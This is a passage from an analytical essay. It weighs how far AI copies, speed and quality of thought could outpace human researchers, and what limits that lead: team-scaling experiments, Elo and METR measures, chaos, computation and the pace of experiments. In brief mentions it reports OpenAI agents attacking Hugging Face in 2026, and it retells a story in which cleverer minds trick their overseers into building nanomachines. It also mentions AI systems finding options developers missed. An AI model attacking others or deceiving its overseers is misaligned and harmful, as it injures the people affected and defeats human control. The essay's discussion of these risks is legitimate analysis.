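where a(N) is 0 for one attempt, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for 100 and only 3.85 for 10,000. On a task that involved classifying the points of a network, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the formula predicts a best score of 82 from 100 of them. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, and the predicted best of ten teams is 92. Cooperation raised the average, and having ten separate teams still allowed for a lucky one. A single team of 100 gets only one attempt, however large it is.

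The experiment also compared more time with more copies. When an agent on the same task worked for 12 hours instead of six, its average score rose by only 0.7 points. Adding a second agent to cooperate with it for the same six hours raised the average by 5.4 points. Doubling the agent's speed would presumably have helped no more than doubling its time, so a second copy was more useful here than a faster one. This may be because a model that has settled on a poor approach keeps working on it.

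Running more copies also sometimes made up for using a weaker model. At equal cost, teams of the small model beat the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol on four of eight tasks.

Teams do not always save time. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) found that teams in which a lead agent waited for four or five helpers beat a single agent but took about 3.5 times as long. The teams' gains were largest on easy tasks, whereas in Wang and colleagues' experiment they were largest where single agents rarely succeeded. The two studies used different models and divided the work differently, and no general rule yet exists for how much a team helps on hard problems.

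### Duplicated work and shared mistakes

Copies of a model start with the same knowledge and habits. If ten thousand of them work on the same problem, they will tend to try the same promising ideas first, and many will repeat work that others have already done. Randomness in how the model selects tokens makes their attempts differ, but all the copies have had the same training.

Copies can avoid some duplicated work by talking to each other, but this takes time. Ten agents form 45 pairs, 100 form 4,950 and 1,024 form more than half a million. In Zhan and colleagues' system, each new finding goes to every other agent, so if all 1,024 agents post one finding each, they have over a million messages to read in total.

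Work is hardest to divide among agents when each step changes the next. The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds* describes 180 experiments with five ways of organising agents. On financial analysis, where different agents could study sales and costs separately, a team with a central coordinator did 81% better than one agent. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where crafting an item changes what the player can craft next, all the teams did 39% to 70% worse. Mistakes multiplied up to 17 times faster in teams that did not share information, and four times faster in teams with a coordinator.

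Shared mistakes are the harder problem. If a model gets a question wrong at random 30% of the time, a majority vote among five copies will be wrong about 16% of the time, and a vote among 101 copies almost never. But if the model has learned something false that always leads it to the same wrong answer, all 101 copies will give that answer. Discussion may make this worse by spreading one agent's mistake to the rest. Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*, an article in Croatian, reports on a game from NTT Research and Harvard in which each agent sees part of a national flag and the group has to agree on the country. Groups of 16 did best, while larger ones split into opposing camps that each confirmed their own guess.

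A quick, reliable way to check answers removes much of the difficulty. If each copy has a 1% chance of solving a problem, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 independent copies will solve it, and a 99% chance with 500 copies. But without a program that recognises correct answers, the developer can't tell the few right ones from the hundreds of wrong ones. This is why so many of the successes involve formal proofs or code with tests. Even a perfect check doesn't help if each copy has no chance of success, as with Vinge's dog.

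Christiano expects machine learning research to follow mathematics, where he says AI produced more advances in October 2026 than people had in the previous decade. He grants that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power. Both differences reduce the value of extra copies, since a mathematician's idea may only need its proof checked, while an idea for training a better model needs an experiment that competes for the same chips.

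### The case for larger returns

Those who expect more from large groups reply that developers have barely begun to train agents to cooperate. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argued that many groups of agents relied on elaborate written instructions, and that this was unlikely to last. Brown has since confirmed that OpenAI sometimes trains its models alongside other agents and gives them tools for sending messages. Earlier models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. *s$^3$* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train teams of four agents, including on problems that no agent could solve alone.

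There are signs that such training works. The OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 divided up their work without being told to. In Zhan and colleagues' larger groups, agents began to choose reviewers by experience and to hand finished code to specialists who merged it. Ethan Mollick, who teaches management, had expected that people would need to design organisations for agents, but in One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm* he concluded that AI can learn to do this too. Results from older models may therefore be too pessimistic. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents* reports that a single agent usually matched or beat a team with the same computing power, but the models included Gemini 2.5, which came out in 2025. By contrast, a September 2026 paper from Microsoft Research and Berkeley found that teams scored higher on some tests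 even when the single agent had plenty of time, and that only a team could finish one of the tasks.

Identical copies may also have advantages that human colleagues lack. The LessWrong forum post *we are headed into an extreme compute overhang* argues that they will understand each other's writing, and that extra training given to one can be shared with all the others. A reader objected that it isn't possible to train a million copies on a million different tasks and then merge them into one model with all their skills. He also questioned whether copies would understand each other's writing, since he sometimes can't understand code he wrote the night before.

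A better objection to Naam's argument is that test scores are a poor measure of output. The last few tests may be far harder to pass than the first half, so a group's score can level off while its output keeps rising. Research also consists of many separate projects, so a developer with a million copies can spread them across unrelated problems, where they hardly get in each other's way. This should bring the exponent closer to 1 as long as there are enough worthwhile projects and enough chips to test them. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats the ability to use more research effort at once as something that itself has to improve, which makes the timing of any acceleration harder to predict.

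Eth and Davidson's argument also depends less on an exponent of 1 than it seems to. They compared how fast AI software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it grew. Human researchers duplicate each other's work too, so the historical record already reflects that duplication. If copies and people both have an exponent of about 0.6, as Ord's comparison suggests, the conclusion hardly changes. If the exponent is 0.6 for people but only 0.2 for copies, the feedback from better AI to faster research is a third as strong as the record implies. None of the experiments described here supports an exponent as high as Chan and colleagues'.

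Brown doubts that groups of agents will make AI research 100 times faster any time soon, but he does not rule out a threefold improvement. Given the exponents Ord measured, a threefold improvement would take only five to nine times as many equally good researchers, and a training cluster could run far more copies than that. If Brown is right, something other than the number of copies will limit the pace.

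## Differences in quality of thought and how they are measured

Brown credited OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result mainly to a more powerful model, not to the number of agents. Researchers can measure speed in tokens per second and count copies, but they have no accepted unit for quality of thought. The oldest arguments about the size of a quality advantage therefore rely on analogies with animals and imagined aliens. Game ratings and test scores have since provided some measurements.

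### Humans and chimpanzees

The comparison with chimpanzees has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A human brain has the same main parts as a chimpanzee's and is only about three times as large.
2. Humans have vastly more power. They decide whether chimpanzees keep their forests, and chimpanzees have no say in the matter.
3. Better thinking accounts for most of that power, since chimpanzees are physically stronger.
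4. So a modest change to a mind can bring an enormous gain in power, and a machine modestly better than people might gain a similar lead over them.

The first two premises are uncontroversial, and they show that similarly built minds can differ enormously in what they achieve. Like Vinge's dog, a chimpanzee, or even a million of them, would not design a rocket, however much time they had.

Critics mostly attack the third premise. A person who grew up alone in a forest would have no language or arithmetic and might live little better than a chimpanzee. Farming and medicine came from knowledge accumulated over many generations, not from any individual brain. The AI researcher François Chollet raised this objection in a 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion.

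One reply is that chimpanzees also live in groups and have had just as long to accumulate knowledge. Human brains can learn far more from others and pass it on, so culture may have multiplied an existing difference between brains. This is a fair defence of the premise, but it weakens the conclusion, because the jump in power may have come from crossing a threshold once, when people became able to preserve knowledge across generations. People are already past that threshold, and so are language models, which learn from human writing. Unlike chimpanzees, which can't use a human library, developers could also read a better machine's notes and use its inventions.

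Chimpanzees and humans are also only one pair of species, and comparing them doesn't show how much power the next improvement of the same size would bring.

### The village idiot and Einstein

In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described a diagram he used in lectures. A mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein appear in that order near the left end of a line that continues far to the right, and the village idiot and Einstein almost touch. Yudkowsky argued that all human brains have the same parts and that Einstein's may have had only minor genetic adjustments, so the distance between any two people must be tiny compared with the distance from a person to a chimpanzee, or to the best possible mind. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006, he told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be far off to the right.

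The diagram is a useful reminder that Einstein's brain doesn't mark the upper limit of thought. But AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of AI progress, notes in *The range of human intelligence* that people sometimes also take it to mean that developers will need little extra work to get AI from the village idiot to Einstein, so AI will pass through the human range very quickly.

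AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* rejects the argument that human intelligence must span a narrow range because human brains are similar. It points out that breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, but that this doesn't show how hard the machine was to design or would be to improve. A brain-dead person may have nearly the same brain structure as a healthy one. A commenter at Overcoming Bias observed that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. The commenter thought this strengthened Yudkowsky's point, but it also means that ranking intelligence by shared brain parts would place a mouse close to Einstein.

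Direct evidence on how much people differ is mixed. A comment in the LessWrong discussion *How Broad Is the Human Cognitive Spectrum* cites 1935 work by the psychologist David Wechsler in which the best person in a thousand was often only two to three times as good as the worst on abilities with an absolute scale. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study by William Shockley in which the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. Both can be true if output depends on several abilities multiplied together. Someone twice as good at each of four such abilities would produce 16 times as much.

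### How long AI took to cross the human range

If the human range were narrow in the sense that matters for AI development, programs should have passed through it quickly. AI Impacts collected several histories that test this. Its StarCraft and image figures come from summaries of its case studies. The table's last row comes from *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* (2026), which used scores on technical and scientific tests to place people and language models on one scale.

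| Task | Starting level | Level reached | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, by 1957 | Above the best person, 2006 | About 49 years |
| Checkers | Respectable amateur, 1952 | World class, 1994 | About 40 years |
| Go | Better than beginners, by 1987 | Above the best person, 2017 | At least 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner | High professional | About 20 years |
| Classifying images | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |
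| Technical and scientific tests | Average person, late 2022 | Domain expert, 2025 | About 3 years |

Chess has the best record of AI progress through the human range. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts with a 1957 program rated around 800, a beginner's level, though AI Impacts could not find a good source for that rating. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2,902, above the highest rating any person had achieved by 2020. Programs therefore gained about 43 points a year over that period. They gained another 656 points by July 2020, or 47 a year, so their rate of progress changed little when they overtook the best players.

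Such histories depend heavily on their starting point. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) points out that in six months, Go programs went from never having beaten a professional in a fair game to beating a world champion. But Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, found that programs had already been better than beginners thirty years earlier. Both are right, because professionals occupy only the top part of the human range. For some other skills, nobody knows when programs passed beginners because, according to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, developers tested them only against experts.

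The results from games contradict the prediction that AI would cross the range of human ability quickly, but the results from recent tests come closer to it. On the Rosetta Stone scale, an average person scores 0.55, a domain expert 2.54 and a top performer 4.53. Models went from the average score to the expert score, half the distance to the top performers, in about three years. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* forecast that they would reach the level of top performers by October 2027.

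The human range may be no narrower on these tests than in chess, even though AI systems crossed it faster. Companies have increased their spending on AI very rapidly, and progress over the same distance takes fewer years when effort grows faster. Language models also learn from text that experts wrote, so they are exposed to expert knowledge during training instead of reaching it through decades of new programs. The recent pace is still the better guide for forecasting similar models. It suggests that developers may have only a few years between a system that is useful for a kind of task and one that beats their specialists at it.

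### The message from the stars

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) addresses how much a better mind could learn from little data. Stars begin to flicker in a pattern that sends Earth one bit a second. People in the story have an average IQ of 140, and nearly all of their best minds work on the message. The flickering stops after about six weeks and 4.2 million bits. Over the next ten years, scientists work out that the bits may form a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. They then use later pictures, which arrive ten years apart, to infer how those objects move.

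Humanity turns out to be living in a simulation, and the senders are slow and rather dim. People learn the senders' psychology, get onto their internet and trick someone into mixing chemicals that build tiny machines. This takes three days for the senders and half a billion years for the people.

Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that a superintelligence could learn far more from the same data than people do. A civilisation of Einsteins could infer a great deal from a few pictures but would still fall far short of the theoretical limit. He illustrates that limit with Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that weighs every computable explanation of the data and favours simple ones. He claims that a superintelligence watching a video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity as a possible theory by the third frame.

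The story's information theory is sound. Each new bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining probability, so a theory that takes 1,000 bits to write down could, in principle, stand out after roughly 1,000 perfectly informative bits. The first picture in the story has over four million bits. People who object that data limit what a mind can deduce still have to show that the limit is near human performance.

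The argument does not establish how large any practical advantage would be, however. Solomonoff induction needs infinite computing power, so a real machine might run out of computation long before it ran out of data. The data must also contain evidence that distinguishes the right theory from its rivals. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity and Newton's theory differ by about one part in a billion, far too little for a webcam to detect. Yudkowsky allows for this by saying only that the machine would consider general relativity, perhaps without preferring it.

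The people in the story also have all three kinds of advantage. They outnumber any team the senders could assemble, think about 60 billion times faster and are cleverer, so their victory doesn't show how much cleverness alone would have achieved. In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky calls reasoning from fiction a fallacy, though he thinks science fiction helps people imagine minds unlike their own.

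### Uneven abilities

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, makes a different comparison with aliens in *An Alien Mind* (2026). He argues that AI and human intelligence come from fundamentally different processes and are "not directly comparable". He writes that a system can be very useful or very dangerous without matching every human ability, as long as it surpasses enough of them. He also says that current training methods improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to measure. He does not estimate the size of the gap in the essay, and he expects it to become harder to judge as models overtake people in more areas.

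The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, deny that general intelligence is a single quantity. They define it as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments. Any overall score has to weight those goals and environments, and they argue that no weighting is better than all the others. Two equally reasonable formulas might therefore give the same system very different scores. Chollet has also questioned whether intelligence is one quantity, as has the philosopher David Thorstad in *Against the singularity hypothesis*.

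Most people score almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and near chance on advanced science questions, while many models do the reverse. A single index cannot capture this difference, so *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, describes each person or model by four abilities and estimates how much each test depends on each ability.

Three of the four bear on current models:

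- On scientific knowledge, models had probably passed every human group, including committees of experts. The best model scored 94.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, compared with 81.2% for domain experts.
- On long practical tasks, such as programming projects, the best models were reaching the level of a skilled generalist.
- On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed average people but were still behind experts. The lab's trend had them catching up with domain experts by spring 2027.

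These estimates date from late August 2026, just before GPT-6 Astra came out, so models may already have surpassed them. They are also uncertain, because the lab had scores for only 6% of the possible pairings of test-takers and tests, and four of its ten runs placed the human groups differently. The lab acknowledges that the lead in science reflects broad recall more than the ability to do research.

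The gap between an AI system and its developers can be large even if intelligence is not one quantity and no single number can measure the gap. If a system beats its developers on every task that matters in some dispute, it is ahead however the tasks are weighted. A system that is worse than its developers at puzzles may still find a security flaw they missed. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect even very capable systems to make some errors that few people would make, so a lead on one task is weak evidence of a lead on another.

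### What an Elo rating measures

Chess players use Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' scores. If one player is d points ahead of another, the first player's expected score is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. Equal players each expect 50%. A player 400 points behind expects 1/11, or about 9%, and one 800 points behind about 1%. By this formula the best person on record, at 2,882, would expect about 2% against the top program of July 2020, at 3,558. That figure is rough, since the program's rating came from a separate list, and ratings are comparable only when the lists share opponents.

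Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how these ratings rise with computing power in Hex, a board game in which two players take turns placing pieces and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. Jones trained about 200 neural networks with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns entirely by playing itself. Each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo points until a program approached perfect play. A program with twice as much computation as its opponent won about two games in three.

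Jones noticed that a very simple contest gives the same odds. Suppose each player draws random numbers and the highest number wins. A player with a draws beats one with b draws with probability

P = a / (a + b)

so twice as many draws win two-thirds of the time. If a is ten times b, P is 10/11, exactly what Elo predicts for a lead of 400 points. In this contest 400 points therefore mean ten times as many tries, although each try is no cleverer than before. Jones suggested that Hex might work in a similar way, with each program choosing from a pool of strategies, but said that the match might be a coincidence.

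*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found that ratings also rose predictably with training computation in Connect Four and Pentago, but the relationship differed from the one in Hex. The rating formula also assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. This isn't true in rock-paper-scissors, so ratings don't predict who will win that game.

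The Arena leaderboard ranks language models by having people compare two models' answers and choose the one they prefer. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) lists Anthropic's best model at 1,503 in March 2026 and OpenAI's at 1,481. The 22-point gap means that voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 53% of the time. It doesn't show which model would solve more hard problems, since voters may not be able to tell whether an answer to a hard problem is correct.

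Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applies a similar idea, with tests in place of opponents. It gives each model a capability rating and each test a difficulty rating. A test that every model passes or every model fails can't show which models are more capable.

Rating scales such as Elo don't show how many times smarter one player is than another. The Elo formula uses only the difference between two players' ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating changes no prediction. A player rated 1,600 is therefore not twice as good as one rated 800, since the same players would then be rated 2,600 and 1,800. Jones set the rating for perfect play in Hex at zero, so all weaker programs had negative ratings.

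### METR's time horizon

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures ability in a more familiar unit, the time tasks take people. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, has AI agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to show how an agent's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* explains that a model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds, on average, half the time on tasks that take people an hour.

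The horizon measures how long a task takes a person, and the model may finish in much less time or much more. A 16-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can work unattended for 16 hours. The horizon also depends on which people are timed. According to *WeirdML Time Horizons*, METR timed professional contractors with about five years' experience and let them use language models on some tasks. People with AI help finish sooner, so the same model gets a shorter horizon than it would if they worked alone.

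Globaia, a website that charts METR's data, put the longest horizon at about 17 hours in April 2026, with a doubling time of 129 days. It also cites METR's warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A model's horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the model fails half the time. To estimate it, METR needs many tasks around that length and some much longer. When a model passes most of the longest tasks, METR has to extrapolate, and a few lucky or unlucky attempts can move the estimate by many hours. METR could add tasks that take weeks, but people would have to complete them to establish how long they take.

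A time horizon has a true zero, so a 16-hour horizon is twice an eight-hour one. But this is a ratio of task lengths, and a small improvement in reliability can double the horizon. If a model has the same chance of a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work, an eight-hour horizon implies a chance of 8.3% an hour, because 0.917 multiplied by itself eight times is about a half. Cutting that chance to 4.2% doubles the horizon to 16 hours. Halving the rate of fatal mistakes may matter enormously to an employer, but it doesn't show that the second model is twice as intelligent.

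METR also can't rank a person on the same scale by dividing one horizon by another. People's own times define the length of each task, so people have no separate horizon.

### Trading training for thinking time

A weaker model can sometimes match a stronger one by thinking for longer, just as GPT-6 Astra scores higher at maximum effort than at low effort. Jones measured the tradeoff between training and computation during play in the board game Hex. His programs chose moves with a tree search, which looks ahead through possible continuations, and he varied how many positions each program could examine. For every tenfold increase in training computation, a program needed about 15 times less computation during play to reach the same rating.

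This surprised him, because he had expected computation during play to help much more than the same amount in training. He reasoned that a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play across all the positions a program might face. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models: extra computation while answering improves only the current answer, though a company can reserve it for difficult or valuable questions.

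The exchange rate between training and running a model determines when more training is worth its cost. Suppose a developer spends T on training a model and P on running it. At Jones's rate, training ten times as much costs another 9T and saves 14/15 of P, so the extra training is worthwhile once P exceeds about 9.6T. A company with many millions of users would train more, but if the model only has to answer one important question, it is much cheaper to let the old model think longer.

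If language models followed Jones's rate, a developer could give last year's model 15 times the computation per question and match a successor trained with ten times as much computation. Matching one trained with a thousand times as much would take 15 × 15 × 15, or 3,375 times the computation per question. That might be practical for reviewing one critical decision but not for checking every line of code. The answer could also arrive too late, unless the model could do much of the extra work in parallel. Wang and colleagues found that teams of a small model sometimes beat a much stronger one at equal cost, which suggests that extra computation per question can substitute for training computation in language models, at least on tasks with a program that scores each attempt.

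Jones's trade-off between training and search has limits in both directions. A program must examine at least one position, so there is a limit to how much search training can replace. His standard search examined 64 positions, and at his rate of exchange, about 34 times more training would let a program play as well by examining just one. Each program also improved with a longer search but then levelled off. More search can't take a program beyond perfect play, and a program that judges poorly which moves are promising can waste most of a larger search.

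Jones also tested only boards up to 9 × 9, and Hex suits this kind of exchange unusually well. The rules allow a program to look ahead without error, and the end of each game shows who won. A language model working on a scientific question may have no comparable way to tell whether its latest idea is an improvement, so extra time may only produce a longer argument for the wrong answer. If the answer depends on a missing measurement, more training or thought will not supply it.

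### Chess with a missing piece

In odds chess, the stronger player starts without one of their pieces, so skill can be weighed against resources. Chess programs tuned for such games can beat grandmasters in fast games when starting without a knight, and many club players when starting without a queen.

Elo ratings can measure the handicap of starting a chess game without a piece. Suppose a program rated 3,500 breaks even against players rated 2,300 when it starts without its queen. With the queen, its expected score against them would be 99.9%, so the queen is worth 1,200 points in those games. This value varies with the opponent and the time allowed. The program has to keep the position complicated until its opponent makes mistakes, and a player with more time makes fewer of them. A careful opponent also exchanges pieces whenever possible, because an extra piece matters more when few others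 remain.

In chess, a large enough advantage in skill can make up for a serious shortage of material, even against experts. But both players can see the whole board, and neither can add pieces, change the rules or switch the other off. A developer can cut off an AI system's computing power, and a system might find an option that its developer had not considered, so we can't use the skill needed to offset a missing queen to calculate how many servers or staff a more skilled system could do without. Skill has limits even in chess, where a player left with only a king cannot win by checkmate, however well they play.

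## Where more intelligence stops helping

Four kinds of limit apply to any thinker, however capable. Some tasks have a best possible result. Some systems magnify tiny errors until nobody can predict what the systems will do. Some problems need more computation than anyone could have, and some facts can be learned only by observation.

### Tasks with a best possible result

Noughts and crosses ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake. Players can fill the nine squares in at most 362,880 different orders, so a laptop can check every possible game in a moment. A child who has learned the right replies will draw against any opponent, including a machine far more intelligent than the child. Checkers is also a draw with perfect play, though researchers only proved this in 2007.

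This ceiling applies only to what a player can force, so a better player may still win more often against opponents who make mistakes. If the first player in tic-tac-toe takes a corner, the only safe reply is the centre, and the other seven lose against perfect play. If the first player takes the centre, all four corners are safe. A machine that opens in the corner should therefore beat careless opponents more often than one that opens in the centre, although neither opening beats a careful opponent.

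A ceiling on performance limits an AI system's lead more when people are already close to it. AI Impacts notes that people should expect a serious disadvantage if they are far below the ceiling on many important skills. Suppose doctors read one kind of scan correctly 98% of the time. No system can beat them by more than two percentage points, though that would still mean 20,000 fewer mistakes in a million scans a year. If doctors were right only 60% of the time, the possible lead would be 40 points. In chess, programs kept gaining rating points for at least fourteen years after passing the best players, so the best human play was well short of the ceiling. Nobody knows where the ceiling is for writing software, running a company or persuading a crowd.

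### Chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Heninger's essay *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (AI Impacts, 2023) uses a simplified pinball table to show how this limits prediction. Three round disks stand in a triangle, and the ball bounces between them without friction. The player wants to keep the ball between the disks as long as possible.

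Suppose the ball's path is off by a small distance d:

1. The ball hits a disk of radius R at a slightly different point, where the surface faces a slightly different way. The difference in angle is at least d/R.
2. The ball leaves at the same angle to the surface as it arrived, which doubles the error. Its direction is now off by at least 2d/R.
3. It travels at least the distance L to the next disk, so by then its position is off by at least 2Ld/R.

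Each bounce multiplies the error by at least 2L/R, so after N bounces

error ≥ d × (2L/R)^N

With disks of radius 2 cm that stand 5 cm apart, each bounce multiplies the error in the ball's position by 5. If the error starts at the width of an atom, a ten-billionth of a metre, it grows by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, after 12 bounces and reaches 2.4 cm. That is more than a disk's radius, so a ball that should have hit the middle of the disk may miss it. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from doing much better, because fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain.

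Better instruments help surprisingly little. A player who could place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre could predict its path for only three or four bounces. Making the placement a million times more precise would add fewer than nine bounces. Heninger allows that a superintelligence with better cameras and machining might predict the ball after eight bounces when people could not, but it would soon reach the same limit.

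Yet some people are much better at pinball than others. Professionals catch the ball on the flippers and aim it up ramps that return it to them, so it spends little time in the chaotic part of the table. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Superintelligence is not omniscience* drew the general lesson that an intelligent agent steers events towards the outcomes it wants and doesn't have to predict everything that might happen. Engineers do the same with a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from another. Its free motion is chaotic, but a fast enough vibration holds it upright.

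*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a forum post, disputes the argument that chaos will keep machines from far surpassing people. Chaos also limits human planning, so the same reasoning would imply that people could never have achieved much. Ruling out a large machine lead would require showing that people have already found nearly all the predictable patterns in the world, which seems unlikely while science is still advancing. Heninger's calculation establishes a limit on one kind of forecast, but it doesn't show how many useful plans depend on such forecasts.

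### Problems too large to compute

A delivery driver wants the shortest round trip through a number of towns. With 20 towns there are about 60 million billion possible routes, and a computer that checked a billion billion a second would finish in less than a tenth of a second. With 30 towns, the same computer would need about 140,000 years.

Some problems can still be solved despite a huge number of possibilities. Better methods rule out most routes without examining them, and mathematicians have found the provably shortest tour through 85,900 points. Nobody has proved that a fast method for all such problems is impossible, though most computer scientists doubt that one exists. For some other problems, there is proof that no fast method exists. For example, perfect play on ever larger chessboards requires computation that grows exponentially with the size of the board, however clever the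 method.

An approximate answer is usually good enough. A delivery company whose routes are 1% too long loses very little, and chess programs beat every human player even though no one has solved chess. A more capable system might find a better approximation, so it can still have a large advantage in quality on problems where exact answers are out of reach.

In chemistry, approximations can fail where exact calculation is impractical. An exact description of 300 interacting quantum particles, each with two possible states, can take 2^300 numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Chemists use simplified equations instead, which work well for many molecules but badly for some reactions. Quantum computers may eventually help with some of these. For now, when chemists can't trust a calculation, they can run the reaction and observe the result.

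### Amodei's limiting factors

An AI system that had read everything would still need to make some new observations, which take longer than thinking, because even a very large collection of data may not contain the right evidence. *Who's working on it*, a post about AI-controlled experiments, argues that experiments reveal causes, while existing data often show only that two things occur together. If people who take a vitamin are healthier, the vitamin may have helped them, or healthy people may be more likely to buy vitamins. Giving the vitamin to a random half of a group would help distinguish between the two explanations.

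In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei asked how far such needs would slow a "country of geniuses". Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) reproduces his analogy. An air force needs planes and pilots, so hiring pilots doesn't help much when it has run out of planes. Economists call the gain from one more pilot the marginal return to labour, and Amodei proposed studying the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an interactive page based on the essay, lists his five limiting factors:

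- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells take time to divide and animals take time to grow.
- **The need for data.** Particle physicists have many theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Chaotic systems are the clearest example.
- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, ethical rules and people's reluctance to change all slow things down.
- **Physical laws.** No signal travels faster than light, for example.

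Amodei still expected very fast progress. AI for Less Suffering, a website that catalogues claims about AI, quotes his estimate that powerful AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He thought intelligence would make it possible to get round many of the other factors over time, but never physical laws.

His estimate is about the rate of discovery, which can rise even if no project gets shorter, because more laboratories can run more projects at once. But a century of biology also contains many chains of projects in which each depends on the result of the one before it.

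### The case for fewer and faster experiments

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), think these limits are weaker than they look. *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page in the book's online supplement, first concedes that even very fast thinkers would sometimes have to wait for experimental results, in line with Amdahl's law.

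They then argue that thinking can replace much of the waiting. A better thinker may find the answer in old data, or think of a quicker test that is just as reliable. It can run many rough tests at once, combine several tests and separate the results afterwards, or build faster instruments. When a few possibilities remain, it may be able to skip the test by designing something that works in all of them.

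A simple example shows how large the savings could be. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain microbe, and each test takes a week:

| Method | Weeks needed |
|---|---|
| Test one compound at a time | About 500 on average |
| Test a mixture of half the remaining compounds each week | 10 |
| Test ten carefully chosen mixtures at once | 1 |

For the last method, the experimenter gives each compound a ten-digit number made of ones and zeros. The first mixture contains every compound whose first digit is 1, the second contains every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. The active compound's number has a 1 for each mixture that kills the microbe and a 0 for each that doesn't. Planning alone has cut the time from nearly ten years to a week, but no plan can make this test shorter than that, since the microbe takes a week to respond. The method also assumes that the compounds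 don't interfere with one another, though real compounds often do.

The historical examples on the Yudkowsky and Soares page support a weaker conclusion than the one Yudkowsky and Soares draw. One example is the Human Genome Project, which mapped most of the genome in its last two years with better methods and equipment, and finished two years early and $300 million under its $3 billion budget. Better instruments clearly sped up the work a great deal, but the project still took 13 years, partly because people spent most of that time developing the methods that made the last stage so quick.

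Yudkowsky and Soares's other main example is Einstein. They count an eight-year wait before astronomers first tested general relativity on new data, during the eclipse of 1919. They argue that the delay didn't matter, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong, so a good enough thinker could have been confident without the eclipse. This is a strong example of getting more from existing evidence, but that evidence came from generations of astronomers observing Mercury, whose motion nobody could have sped up.

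A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid most of Amodei's bottlenecks. The question is fair, since nobody can list every alternative that a better thinker might find, but it gives no reason to expect that any particular bottleneck can be sped up or avoided. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest building a bacterium that responds to radio signals, so that an AI could run biological experiments without slow human helpers. Someone would first have to make the bacterium work, though, presumably through experiments at the ordinary speed.

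Both sides lack worked examples. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* calls for engineers to estimate how much sooner a technology would arrive with a large number of AI workers, first at human speed and then at a hundred times that speed. Epoch AI could think of only one public attempt, Damon Binder's study of solar power in an economy with abundant robot labour, which found that such a system could double in size within weeks.

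### A vaccine in 342 days

The development of Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine in 2020 is a useful test because the dates are well known and the people involved were already trying to work as fast as they could. The period runs from 11 January, when Chinese authorities shared the virus's genetic sequence, to 18 December, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised emergency use.

| Stage | Days | What took the time |
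|---|---|---|
| Choosing the vaccine's sequence | 2 | Thinking |
| Making the first batch for human trials | 25 | Chemistry and manufacturing |
| Testing and shipping the batch, getting permission, starting the first trial | 38 | Laboratory checks and rules |
| Small trials, and preparing the large one | 133 | Biology, rules and planning |
| Large trial of 30,000 people | 126 | Biology and rules |
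| FDA review | 18 | Rules and thinking |

Choosing the sequence took two of the 342 days. Making that step instant would have brought the vaccine forward from 18 to 16 December, which broadly fits Amodei's argument.

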